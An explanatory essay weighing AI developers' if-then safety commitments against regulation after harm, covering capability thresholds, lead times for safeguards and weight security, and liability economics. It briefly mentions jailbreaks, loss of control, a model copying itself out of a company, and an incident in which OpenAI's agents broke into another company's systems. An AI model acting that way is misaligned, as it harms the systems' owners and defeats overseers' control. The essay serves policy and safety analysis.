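# Committing to AI safeguards before dangerous capabilities arrive, compared with regulating after harm

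## What it means to commit before a capability arrives

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 these companies have published promises that if a future model turns out to have a dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place before it reaches users. Other developers and policymakers think instead that rules should follow evidence of real harm.

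A proactive commitment is a promise or rule, made before a capability exists, that specifies which safeguards must be in place once it does. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability, such as blocking misuse, monitoring the model or securing its weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model). Reactive regulation is the rules, liability and enforcement that follow observed harm or incidents.

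### The parts of a commitment

A commitment that outsiders can check needs five parts: a trigger, a safeguard, a date by which the safeguard must be ready, a fallback if it is not, and someone to enforce the commitment. If a company promises only to "develop AI responsibly", outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken its promise.

The trigger is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability that activates the rest of the commitment. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) looked for abilities that might emerge fairly soon and would carry either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He left out dangers that a quick and cheap measure would remove, since a developer can just take that measure. Anthropic's first threshold, which he quotes, was defined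 by comparing the danger from a model with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. This is a threshold of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and that baseline can include rivals' models.

Each threshold then needs its own safeguard. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, compared the three leading policies in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic and OpenAI had tied safeguards to capability levels. Google DeepMind had listed security and deployment measures and would choose among them case by case, though it planned to match measures to capability levels in a later version.

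Such commitments seldom set a calendar date, because nobody knows when a capability will appear. Under Anthropic's first policy, the company would instead test its models each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It aimed to have the tests trigger a warning while effective compute was still about sixfold below the real threshold, so that a model that only just passed a test would still be below the level of concern when training stopped.

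If the capability arrives before the safeguards, the fallback applies. Its strict form is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release until the safeguards are ready. Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI would not deploy a model if its risk after safeguards remained above "medium", and would not develop it further if that risk remained above "high". Some developers soften the fallback with an escape clause, which lets them relax the commitment under stated conditions, usually when a rival does not match it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggested such a clause in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer could carry on if other companies' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other remedy, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

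Enforcement is the weakest part of most of these schemes. METR proposed five components for a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability meant that outsiders could verify and criticise what the developer did, and that the developer would not rewrite the policy hastily or in secret. These conditions are useful, but they give nobody the power to fine the developer or stop a release.

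### Acting after the harm

Reactive regulation works through liability, new rules and recalls. Under liability, a court makes a company pay for an injury it caused, which gives other companies a reason to take care. Legislatures and agencies also pass rules after incidents, once investigators have found a cause that a rule could remove. In a recall, a manufacturer or regulator takes a defective product out of use. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have already downloaded.

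For some harms, responding after they occur is probably the better choice, as Karnofsky concedes. In his example, if a model made fraud much easier, the first incidents might lead banks to invest in detection, perhaps using the same sort of AI, and losses could fall before they became very serious. He also thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, so it is better to notice them and react. The case for committing early therefore applies to a narrower class of dangers, mostly sudden and very large ones.

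### How an if-then commitment differs from a pause, a ban and a duty to disclose

AI developers' proactive commitments have mostly been if-then commitments. The developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying if they are not. People sometimes mistake an if-then commitment for one of three other things.

An unconditional pause stops work whatever the tests show. METR edited its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it was offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could reliably achieve one. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, a small example of an unconditional delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a proactive step and said that no security or safety risk had prompted it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing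 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A precautionary ban forbids an activity outright or until someone shows that it is safe, so the developer bears the burden of proof from the start. An if-then commitment leaves a model unrestricted until a test gives a warning, but it can closely resemble a ban. METR thought a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely if a model showed an ability so dangerous that nobody yet knows how to contain it, such as the potential to cause human extinction. Karnofsky saw a case for keeping a model's weights private once the model could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction, which amounts to a conditional ban on releasing the weights publicly.

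A developer whose only duty is to disclose must publish what it has found but can still release the model. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the pledges that sixteen companies made in May 2024, contains both promises to act and promises to explain. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below them. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, so a company that consulted nobody could keep this promise by saying so.

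### Degrees of bindingness

A commitment is binding when someone other than the party that made it can penalize or block a breach. Most published commitments don't meet this standard, and some fall far short of it.

The weakest form of commitment is a public goal. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, or ways to get around a model's restrictions, that would match all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company said it had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October 2026. If the work had gone badly, the company could have changed the goal and kept the old version on the same page.

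A safety framework is a developer's published policy setting out its thresholds, tests and safeguards. It constrains the developer somewhat, because staff plan their work around it and critics can compare it with what the company does. But the company can also rewrite it. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023, and the company comprehensively rewrote it in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect that July. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month limit. It judged that this had posed minimal risk and extended the limit to six months in the next version, arguing that short intervals led to rushed tests. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic did not need any outsider's agreement to make it.

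A developer that makes a pledge to governments is making a promise to bodies with power, but the pledge adds no penalty for breaking it. The Seoul signatories kept the right to change their approach, provided they explained the change in public. Four developers had made an earlier pledge, at the 2023 summit at Bletchley, in England, to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three of them had yet to give the British government's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

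A commitment becomes fully binding once a legislature puts it into a statute with penalties, as California and New York have begun to do. Karnofsky wanted to get there in stages. Companies would try voluntary commitments for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and legislators would then base regulations on what had proved practical. In 2024 he thought it was too early for the law to prescribe particular if-then commitments, because the tests and safeguards were still experimental. The drawback of waiting is that developers can abandon their promises with few consequences in the meantime.

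### Karnofsky's example

Karnofsky built his primer around one commitment, which he describes in enough detail to show how much a developer has to decide beforehand. The danger is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to use it to kill. A widely available model with the same knowledge would make that expertise accessible to anyone who wanted to use it that way.

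He defines the trigger in terms of a person the model might help, someone with ill intent, a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep knowledge of the field. A model crosses the threshold if its interactive advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, with the Covid-19 pandemic as one point of reference.

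Once a model has this ability, the developer needs two safeguards. First, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice out of it. Training the model to refuse is not enough, since users in 2024 could still get around refusals with certain patterns of dialogue. One way to check the protection is to have a team of testers, perhaps from outside the company, try to break it, and to accept it only if they fail. Second, the developer must secure the weights so that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training, and protection against jailbreaks will then be useless. Karnofsky points to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on the security needed against different kinds of attacker.

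A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky writes that in practice this probably means pausing further development once there are signs that the threshold is near. METR's version from a year earlier set different responses for inadequate misuse protection and inadequate security. A developer that lacked protection against misuse would withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. If its security was inadequate, it would protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security was adequate.

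Karnofsky sees this as a compromise between people who expect the capability soon and people who doubt it will ever come. Those who are worried get safeguards early, while the doubters give up little beyond the cost of running tests. This holds only if the tests are roughly right, and he grants that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has the capability. He also assumes, without arguing for it, that some version of the commitment does more good than harm. Whether it does depends on which weapons count and what would be lost through delay, and METR expected the dangerous knowledge to come along with very useful abilities in medical research. When Karnofsky wrote, he judged that even the best models were not close to the threshold, but developers have since reached several thresholds that they set for themselves.

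### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the promise to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever safety procedures fell behind as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general account of such policies a week later, credited much of the thinking to the researcher Paul Christiano, and warned that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework by the middle of 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development and deployment in the policies it compared. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Samsung, Mistral AI and the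 Chinese company Zhipu.ai, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France. The British government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* that 27 countries had also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. By then each company had its own name for much the same thing. Later that year, Karnofsky's primer grouped them all as "if-then commitments", a term he credited to another paper.

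### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument for committing early has five premises. It may hold for one danger and fail for another.

1. Some harms cannot be corrected afterwards. If courts, new rules or a recall could put the damage right, waiting for evidence would cost much less.

2. Safeguards take longer to build than the warning lasts. What matters is the lead time, the time needed to design, build and test a safeguard or to pass and apply a law. A developer that could finish the work between the first sign of danger and the danger itself would have no need to start sooner.

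3. Decisions made in advance are better than decisions made under pressure. Irreversible harm and long lead times are reasons to prepare early, but a company can prepare without promising anything. The reason for a promise is that people may judge worse with a finished model in hand and money waiting on its release. Against this, people who decide early know less about the danger, and Karnofsky notes that some critics think weighing costs and benefits ahead of time will never be useful.

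4. Thresholds can be defined and detected. METR was unsure of this in 2023: it wanted tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly giving false alarms, and did not take it for granted that anyone could build them.

5. The promise will be kept when rivals press. If cautious developers slow down and incautious ones do not, METR warned, such policies could fail to reduce the risk and might even increase it.

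## Harms that cannot be corrected afterwards

The first premise of the argument for committing early is plausible for a few of the harms AI might cause and doubtful for others.

### When people can learn from accidents

Suppose a car has a faulty brake. Some drivers crash, investigators find the fault, and the manufacturer recalls the car. Acting after the harm works here because the first crashes injure only a small share of the people the fault could have injured. Crashes also leave wreckage and witnesses, so people notice them and investigators can trace the cause. And they happen slowly enough for the recall to prevent most of them.

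Regulators can learn from accidents even when the harm is irreversible, as it is for the people who die in a crash. Regulating after harm is tolerable when the first accidents are small compared with those the regulation prevents. It fails when the first accident is the catastrophe, or when damage builds up before anyone has identified the cause. *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, gives two examples of slow damage, both from the inventor Thomas Midgley Jr. His lead additive for petrol caused lead poisoning, and his refrigerant Freon released chemicals that depleted the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both, but the bans could not undo the poisoning.

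### What the threat of a lawsuit can do

The prospect of liability can also prevent a first accident. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell examined when this incentive is enough and when an authority should set safety rules instead. He compared the two systems by who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

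A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), expresses the argument mathematically. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the company has assets of only y, and the probability that someone sues is q, so it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), because it cannot lose more than it owns and loses nothing if nobody sues. If it has assets of 100, could do harm of 1,000 and has a 50% chance of being sued, it will take only as much care as if it were certain to pay for harm of 50.

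Regulation avoids this problem, since the company must take the required care however little it owns. But in Shavell's model the regulator knows only the average risk, not the risk from each company, so it sets one standard for all of them. Safer companies then spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. It is often best to combine regulation with liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would alone, and the threat of liability leads the riskier companies to exceed it. But if lawsuits are unlikely enough, or companies' assets small enough, liability adds nothing to regulation.

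Liability does have a cost advantage, because courts have no work to do until harm occurs. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) also describes a remedy for cases where some injurers escape lawsuits. If only half of them have to pay, a court can restore the incentive to take care by doubling the damages. Higher damages do not help when the injurer could not have paid even the original sum.

For everyday harms from AI, liability is mostly the better approach, because a developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does and a large developer can pay for ordinary damage. Liability works less well for a catastrophe. Karnofsky, in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and, by 2024, $13.8 trillion in lost output. No AI developer could pay for a disaster on that scale. The victims might also struggle to prove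 that one company's model caused it, since an attacker could have used textbooks or a rival's model as well.

Shavell's comparison therefore supports safety rules for the largest harms, but it does not establish when to write them. A regulator can write a standard after the first accident of a given kind and still prevent the second. Whether to act before the first accident depends on what people expect to learn by waiting and what they can still change by then.

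### The value of keeping options open

Economists first studied this problem for wilderness land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered land that could be developed but never restored, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis of irreversible investments the same year. People who leave the land alone can still develop it after they learn what it is worth, but if they develop it now, they cannot act on what they learn. Preservation therefore has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

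The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing now would bring a benefit of 10 but carry a 5 per cent chance of a harm of 100. The expected gain is 10 − 5 = 5. If the developer waits a year, the benefit falls to 9, but by then the developer will know whether the model is dangerous and will publish only if it is safe. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so waiting is better even though publishing now would be worthwhile. Suppose instead that the developer could recall the weights after a harm of only 5. Even if the recall wiped out the whole benefit, the expected gain from publishing now would be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, and there would be no reason to wait.

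This result has limits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. But some knowledge about AI comes only from using it, so a developer that waits will not get that knowledge. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it also breaks down when people are very reluctant to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

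Precaution can also do irreversible harm, as the OECD notes of policies in general. If precaution delays a medical treatment, some patients will die before it arrives. So the argument supports whichever choice keeps the most options open, which will not always be the most cautious one. An if-then commitment does fairly well by this standard, because a developer can release a model later but cannot take back weights that people have already copied.

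### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), applies this kind of reasoning to generative AI. They imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary education, where schools might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

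In their model, a sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, μ × λ × η × D. Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, η is the chance that the sector would be unable to stop using the technology, and D is the present value of all the output and damage at stake. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should adopt, beginning with those where the damage would be smallest.

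Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate their model with a new technology that has a 20 per cent chance of leading to disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Under their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that one is coming from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

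Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could cause is large. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster growth means a worse disaster. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

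In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to ban it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Such a ban closely resembles a proactive commitment.

The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the numbers behind them are hugely uncertain. They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology. If early use speeds up this learning, some experimentation may be worthwhile. They add that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse. This supports building safeguards more than it supports delaying adoption for its own sake.

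### Three policies compared

The best policy depends on the size of the possible harm. In an invented example, a new model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000. Safeguards cost 5 and remove 90 per cent of the loss. A test that always identifies a dangerous model costs 1. The developer can react after the harm, apply the safeguards to every model, or test every model and apply the safeguards only to those found dangerous. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, first for a loss of 1,000 and then for a loss capped at 50.

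| Policy | Loss of 1,000 | Loss capped at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| React after the harm | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 2% × 50 = 1 |
| Always apply safeguards | 5 + 2% × 100 = 7 | 5 + 2% × 5 = 5.1 |
| Apply safeguards if the test fires | 1 + 2% × (5 + 100) = 3.1 | 1 + 2% × (5 + 5) = 1.2 |

With the large loss, testing first is by far the cheapest policy and reacting is the most expensive. With the small loss, reacting is the cheapest, and it would still be the cheapest, at 1.1, if the developer also had to pay for the safeguards after the first incident. The chance of danger is the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the loss.

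The cap can represent a harm that is small by nature, or a potentially large one that people can stop early. A loss that would otherwise reach 1,000 belongs in the right-hand column if a recall would stop it at 50. The case for committing early therefore depends on both the size of a harm and whether people can reverse or halt it.

With these numbers, testing becomes cheaper than reacting once the loss exceeds about 61, while applying safeguards to every model becomes cheaper than reacting once the loss exceeds about 278. For losses between these figures, a conditional commitment is worthwhile but a blanket requirement costs more than it saves. The example makes the conditional policy look better than it would be in practice, because real tests miss some dangerous models and raise false alarms about harmless ones, and the developer may not have its safeguards ready when a test flags a model.

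### Which AI harms fit the premise

Mass-casualty misuse, such as an attack with a biological weapon, is the clearest example of a harm that cannot be corrected afterwards. The first incident could kill a very large number of people, and a contagious disease could spread faster than the response. The size of this danger also depends on factors other than AI. Karnofsky notes that strict controls on key materials and on DNA synthesis might make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. If governments had such controls, developers would have less reason to commit to safeguards early.

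The theft of a model's weights may do no immediate damage, but nobody can reverse it once the thief has made copies. If the model has no dangerous abilities, the theft is mainly a commercial loss, so strong protection is worthwhile only when the model could do serious harm. Another reason to invest in security early, according to Karnofsky, is that it protects against many threats at once, perhaps including some nobody has thought of yet.

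Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Regulating after harm only works if people can still intervene, and in a severe case they could not. Smaller cases, in which people regained control, could provide warnings. This danger is a stronger reason for early commitment if a severe case is likely and smaller ones would not come first, but both are hard to estimate.

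Karnofsky's example of a harm to handle by reacting is fraud, which meets the conditions for learning from accidents. Victims usually notice that money is missing, each loss is limited, and one fraud does not prevent anyone from responding to the next.

Regulating after harm also mostly works for bias, though bias is harder to detect. A person whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job may never learn why, but an investigator who compares thousands of decisions can find the pattern. The company can then correct the system and compensate the people affected. This works only if the company has kept records of its decisions, so companies should be required to keep them before any harm occurs.

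Gradual social harms, such as a slow decline in what pupils learn, are the most awkward case. Karnofsky concedes that reaction may suit harms like these, which build up from many small incidents, because foresight is limited. But the reaction may still come too late. Leaded petrol did its damage gradually, and the schools in Acemoglu and Lensman's example might be unable to go back. It makes sense to start measuring such harms early, even if nobody can yet say which safeguard to require.

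### Whether an imagined loss can justify any precaution

One objection to reasoning from very large losses is that anyone can win the argument by imagining a larger one. The Oman Observer commentary accepts that a pause in AI development may be advisable, but says the fears behind it should rest on "more than speculation". Suppose the chance of harm in the invented example were one in a million instead of 2 per cent, and the loss 10 million instead of 1,000. Reacting after harm would then have an expected loss of 10, compared with 6 for applying safeguards to every model, so the safeguards would appear justified even though the danger is almost certainly absent.

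Imagining an enormous benefit, such as a cure that a delay would postpone, could justify taking almost any risk, just as imagining an enormous harm could justify almost any precaution. So both sides need evidence for their numbers. Karnofsky's weapons example at least describes who would use the model, what help they would need and how testers could check whether the model can provide it. Past pandemics also give some idea of the possible damage.

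A conditional commitment also limits what developers must do about a speculative danger. In the one-in-a-million example, testing first costs about 2, and nearly all developers would run the test and never need the safeguards. This is only a partial defence, because a thousand imagined dangers would require a thousand tests. Developers still have to choose which dangers are credible enough to test for, and will sometimes choose badly.

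Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis gives the objection some support. They find that any chance of large damages lengthens the best delay, even when the expected damage is small. As the new technology's growth rate approaches the rate at which people discount the future, the best level of adoption falls almost to zero. That is close to the conclusion critics fear, but it depends on damage continuing to grow in proportion to the technology's capabilities. At any growth rate below that limit, each sector's delay eventually ends, because the estimated probability of disaster falls as time passes without one. A precaution based on the same reasoning should weaken as evidence of safety accumulates, however large the loss it was meant to prevent.

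## Why safeguards must be started before they are needed

Even when a harm cannot be corrected afterwards, developers and legislators need to start early only if safeguards and laws take longer to prepare than the time between the first warning and the harm. This is the argument's second premise, and it is clearly true of some safeguards but doubtful for others.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The general problem is older than today's AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is hard to control both early and late. While it is new, people could change it cheaply, but they know too little about its effects to choose the right changes. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early twentieth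 century, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. It could not have foreseen the much larger effects cars would have later.

AI systems are already becoming hard to change in this way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A few models also underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so fixing a fault in a model after release can disrupt all the applications that depend on it.

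Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and policies that they could correct quickly and cheaply after discovering a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. This makes a short lead time valuable, since a government that can pass a rule in six months can wait longer for evidence than one that needs five years.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work or even do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The first edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned more strongly that if capabilities suddenly leapt ahead, waiting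 could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

In Collingridge's account, people who wait find that the technology has become too entrenched to change. The evidence dilemma includes another danger, that the damage could come before the evidence, even if the technology is still easy to change.

Acting too early can also be a mistake. Some governments require extra risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which these thresholds do not count.

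Waiting does not always produce clear evidence. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn how much its models could help with dangerous biology, but the results remained ambiguous. One reason is that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the first AI rules should help people identify and study the risks, and they propose 15 regulatory goals for doing so. They also warn that calls for more evidence have delayed regulation before, as with tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Rules that help identify risks are a sensible early step because they are useful even if the danger turns out to be small. But they only provide information, and someone still has to build the safeguards.

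An if-then commitment may also ease the dilemma, because new evidence triggers a measure that the developer has already chosen. This works only if the developer can get the measure ready in time.

### How long safeguards take

Anthropic promised stricter safeguards in September 2023 and activated them 20 months later, in May 2025. The work itself probably took less time, because none of the company's models needed the safeguards for most of that period. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to apply them to its next leading model only after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. That left about three months, but researchers had already developed the main protection against misuse, a set of filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. A company starting from nothing would probably have needed more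 than three months, though perhaps fewer than 20.

The first version of a safeguard also needs correcting. Anthropic said it started before it knew that the model required the protections partly because it expected its initial version to have flaws. The company explained in its announcement that starting early let it develop, test and refine the protections before they became necessary.

Protecting a model's weights from the most capable thieves takes much longer. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop:

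| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's benchmarks include four independent layers of security for SL4 and eight for SL5. At SL5, a company would also keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model was serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic was still quoting that judgement in February 2026. Companies do not publish their levels, but in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were somewhere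 between SL2 and SL3.

RAND generally advises companies to master one security level before paying for the next. But a company that must move up several levels within a few years should identify the slowest measures and start them in parallel, since some may take years. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint towards security level 5 (SL5), written by people who helped develop the RAND levels.

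*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on security work that companies must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings, hardware and staff vetting. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so an AI developer must request them while the chip is still being designed. The non-profit task force behind the standard started in March 2025 and wants developers to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer could then wait until it needed the full measures, and have them working within six months of deciding to adopt them.

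Even this schedule may be too slow, because models that need SL5 security could arrive before it is in place. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

Laws can take longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and legislators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, 64 months after the proposal. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months into this process. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

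Legislation could take less than the Act's 64 months. Two years of that time came after the Act was in force, partly to let companies and regulators prepare, and a legislature facing an emergency could move faster. But even a much quicker process would be slow compared with AI development, since the best models improve significantly from month to month.

### How much warning developers get

OpenAI's ratings of its own models are one measure of warning time. Its Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cyber capability, "High" and "Critical". A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

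On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was taking a precautionary approach. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model to reach Critical.

In practice, OpenAI had less time than this. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, had already announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company reached that conclusion after a few days of new test results, about six months after the first High rating. Even before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to protect the model's weights from theft and stop it from taking harmful actions of its own.

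OpenAI did have some earlier notice. In the system card for a previous model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it wrote that it expected its models to reach High in the near future. It also published the first version of its framework in December 2023, almost three years before it classified Astra as Critical. A developer that starts preparing when it writes down a threshold has far more time than one that waits until a model comes close. This is a strong practical reason to commit early, but only if the developer starts the work when it makes the commitment.

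The seven-month figure comes from one case at OpenAI, which chose both the thresholds and the ratings. OpenAI gave the High rating as a precaution, so the model may not have had that level of ability. The next dangerous capability could come with more warning or none.

### Comparing the two times

When a safeguard takes longer to build than the warning lasts, the developer has to start before the first signal of danger to have it ready in time. If the safeguard takes L months to build, the danger arrives W months after the first signal and the developer starts h months before that signal, the safeguard will be L − W − h months late. A result of zero or less means it is ready in time. For example, if a safeguard takes 12 months to build and the danger arrives seven months after the first signal, a developer who starts at the signal will finish 12 − 7 − 0 = 5 months late. To finish in time,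 the developer would have to start at least five months before the signal.

The table applies a seven-month warning to this example and the lead times above, assuming that all the work in the lead time starts at the first signal.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Months late |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative safeguard | 12 months | 5 |
| Anthropic's stricter safeguards | 3 to 20 months | 0 to 13 |
| SL5, from the start of the task force to its target | 34 to 57 months | 27 to 50 |
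| SL5, after years of preparation | 6 months | 0 |
| EU enforcement powers | 64 months | 57 |

These comparisons are rough, because the warning would differ for each danger and the SL5 figures are targets. But a seven-month warning would have to be several times longer to leave enough time for an EU law or for building SL5 security from scratch. Filters against misuse might be ready in time, especially if a company already has an earlier version to improve.

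Developers can change some software safeguards quickly. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters within days or weeks of discovering a new way around them. OpenAI judged its protections for Astra sufficient for release less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. However, it had been improving its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and it still delayed parts of Astra's development and release to finish the work. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the possible Critical rating and a separate incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems, had made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent.

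When a safeguard is late, the developer can hold the model back, release it and leave people without the protection, or compromise by giving only a few trusted users access. In the example, the delay or the gap in protection would last five months.

Under METR's scheme, a developer that lacks protections against misuse has to delay only the use of a model, while one with poor security for the weights also has to stop building similar models. Fixing security late therefore disrupts more of the developer's work, and security also takes the longest to fix.

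### The risk of building the wrong safeguard

Critics of early action can accept these lead times and still object that early work may go into the wrong safeguards. Anthropic faced this problem in 2023, when it described the safeguards for its next safety level in detail but left the later levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what much more capable models would require.

The roughly 30 specialists RAND interviewed for its report disagreed about what the highest levels of security need. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The SL5 draft requires companies to screen outside data for hidden attacks on their models, although nobody yet has a reliable way to detect attacks by sophisticated adversaries. Starting early on that problem means paying for research that may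 not succeed.

The best reply is Karnofsky's point that security protects against many threats at once, so a developer can build it before knowing which threat will come first. Thiergart and colleagues add that defences against foreign spies overlap substantially with defences against an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, which works against both threats because model weights are very large files. The limit also forced the company to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which improved its ability to detect other attacks.

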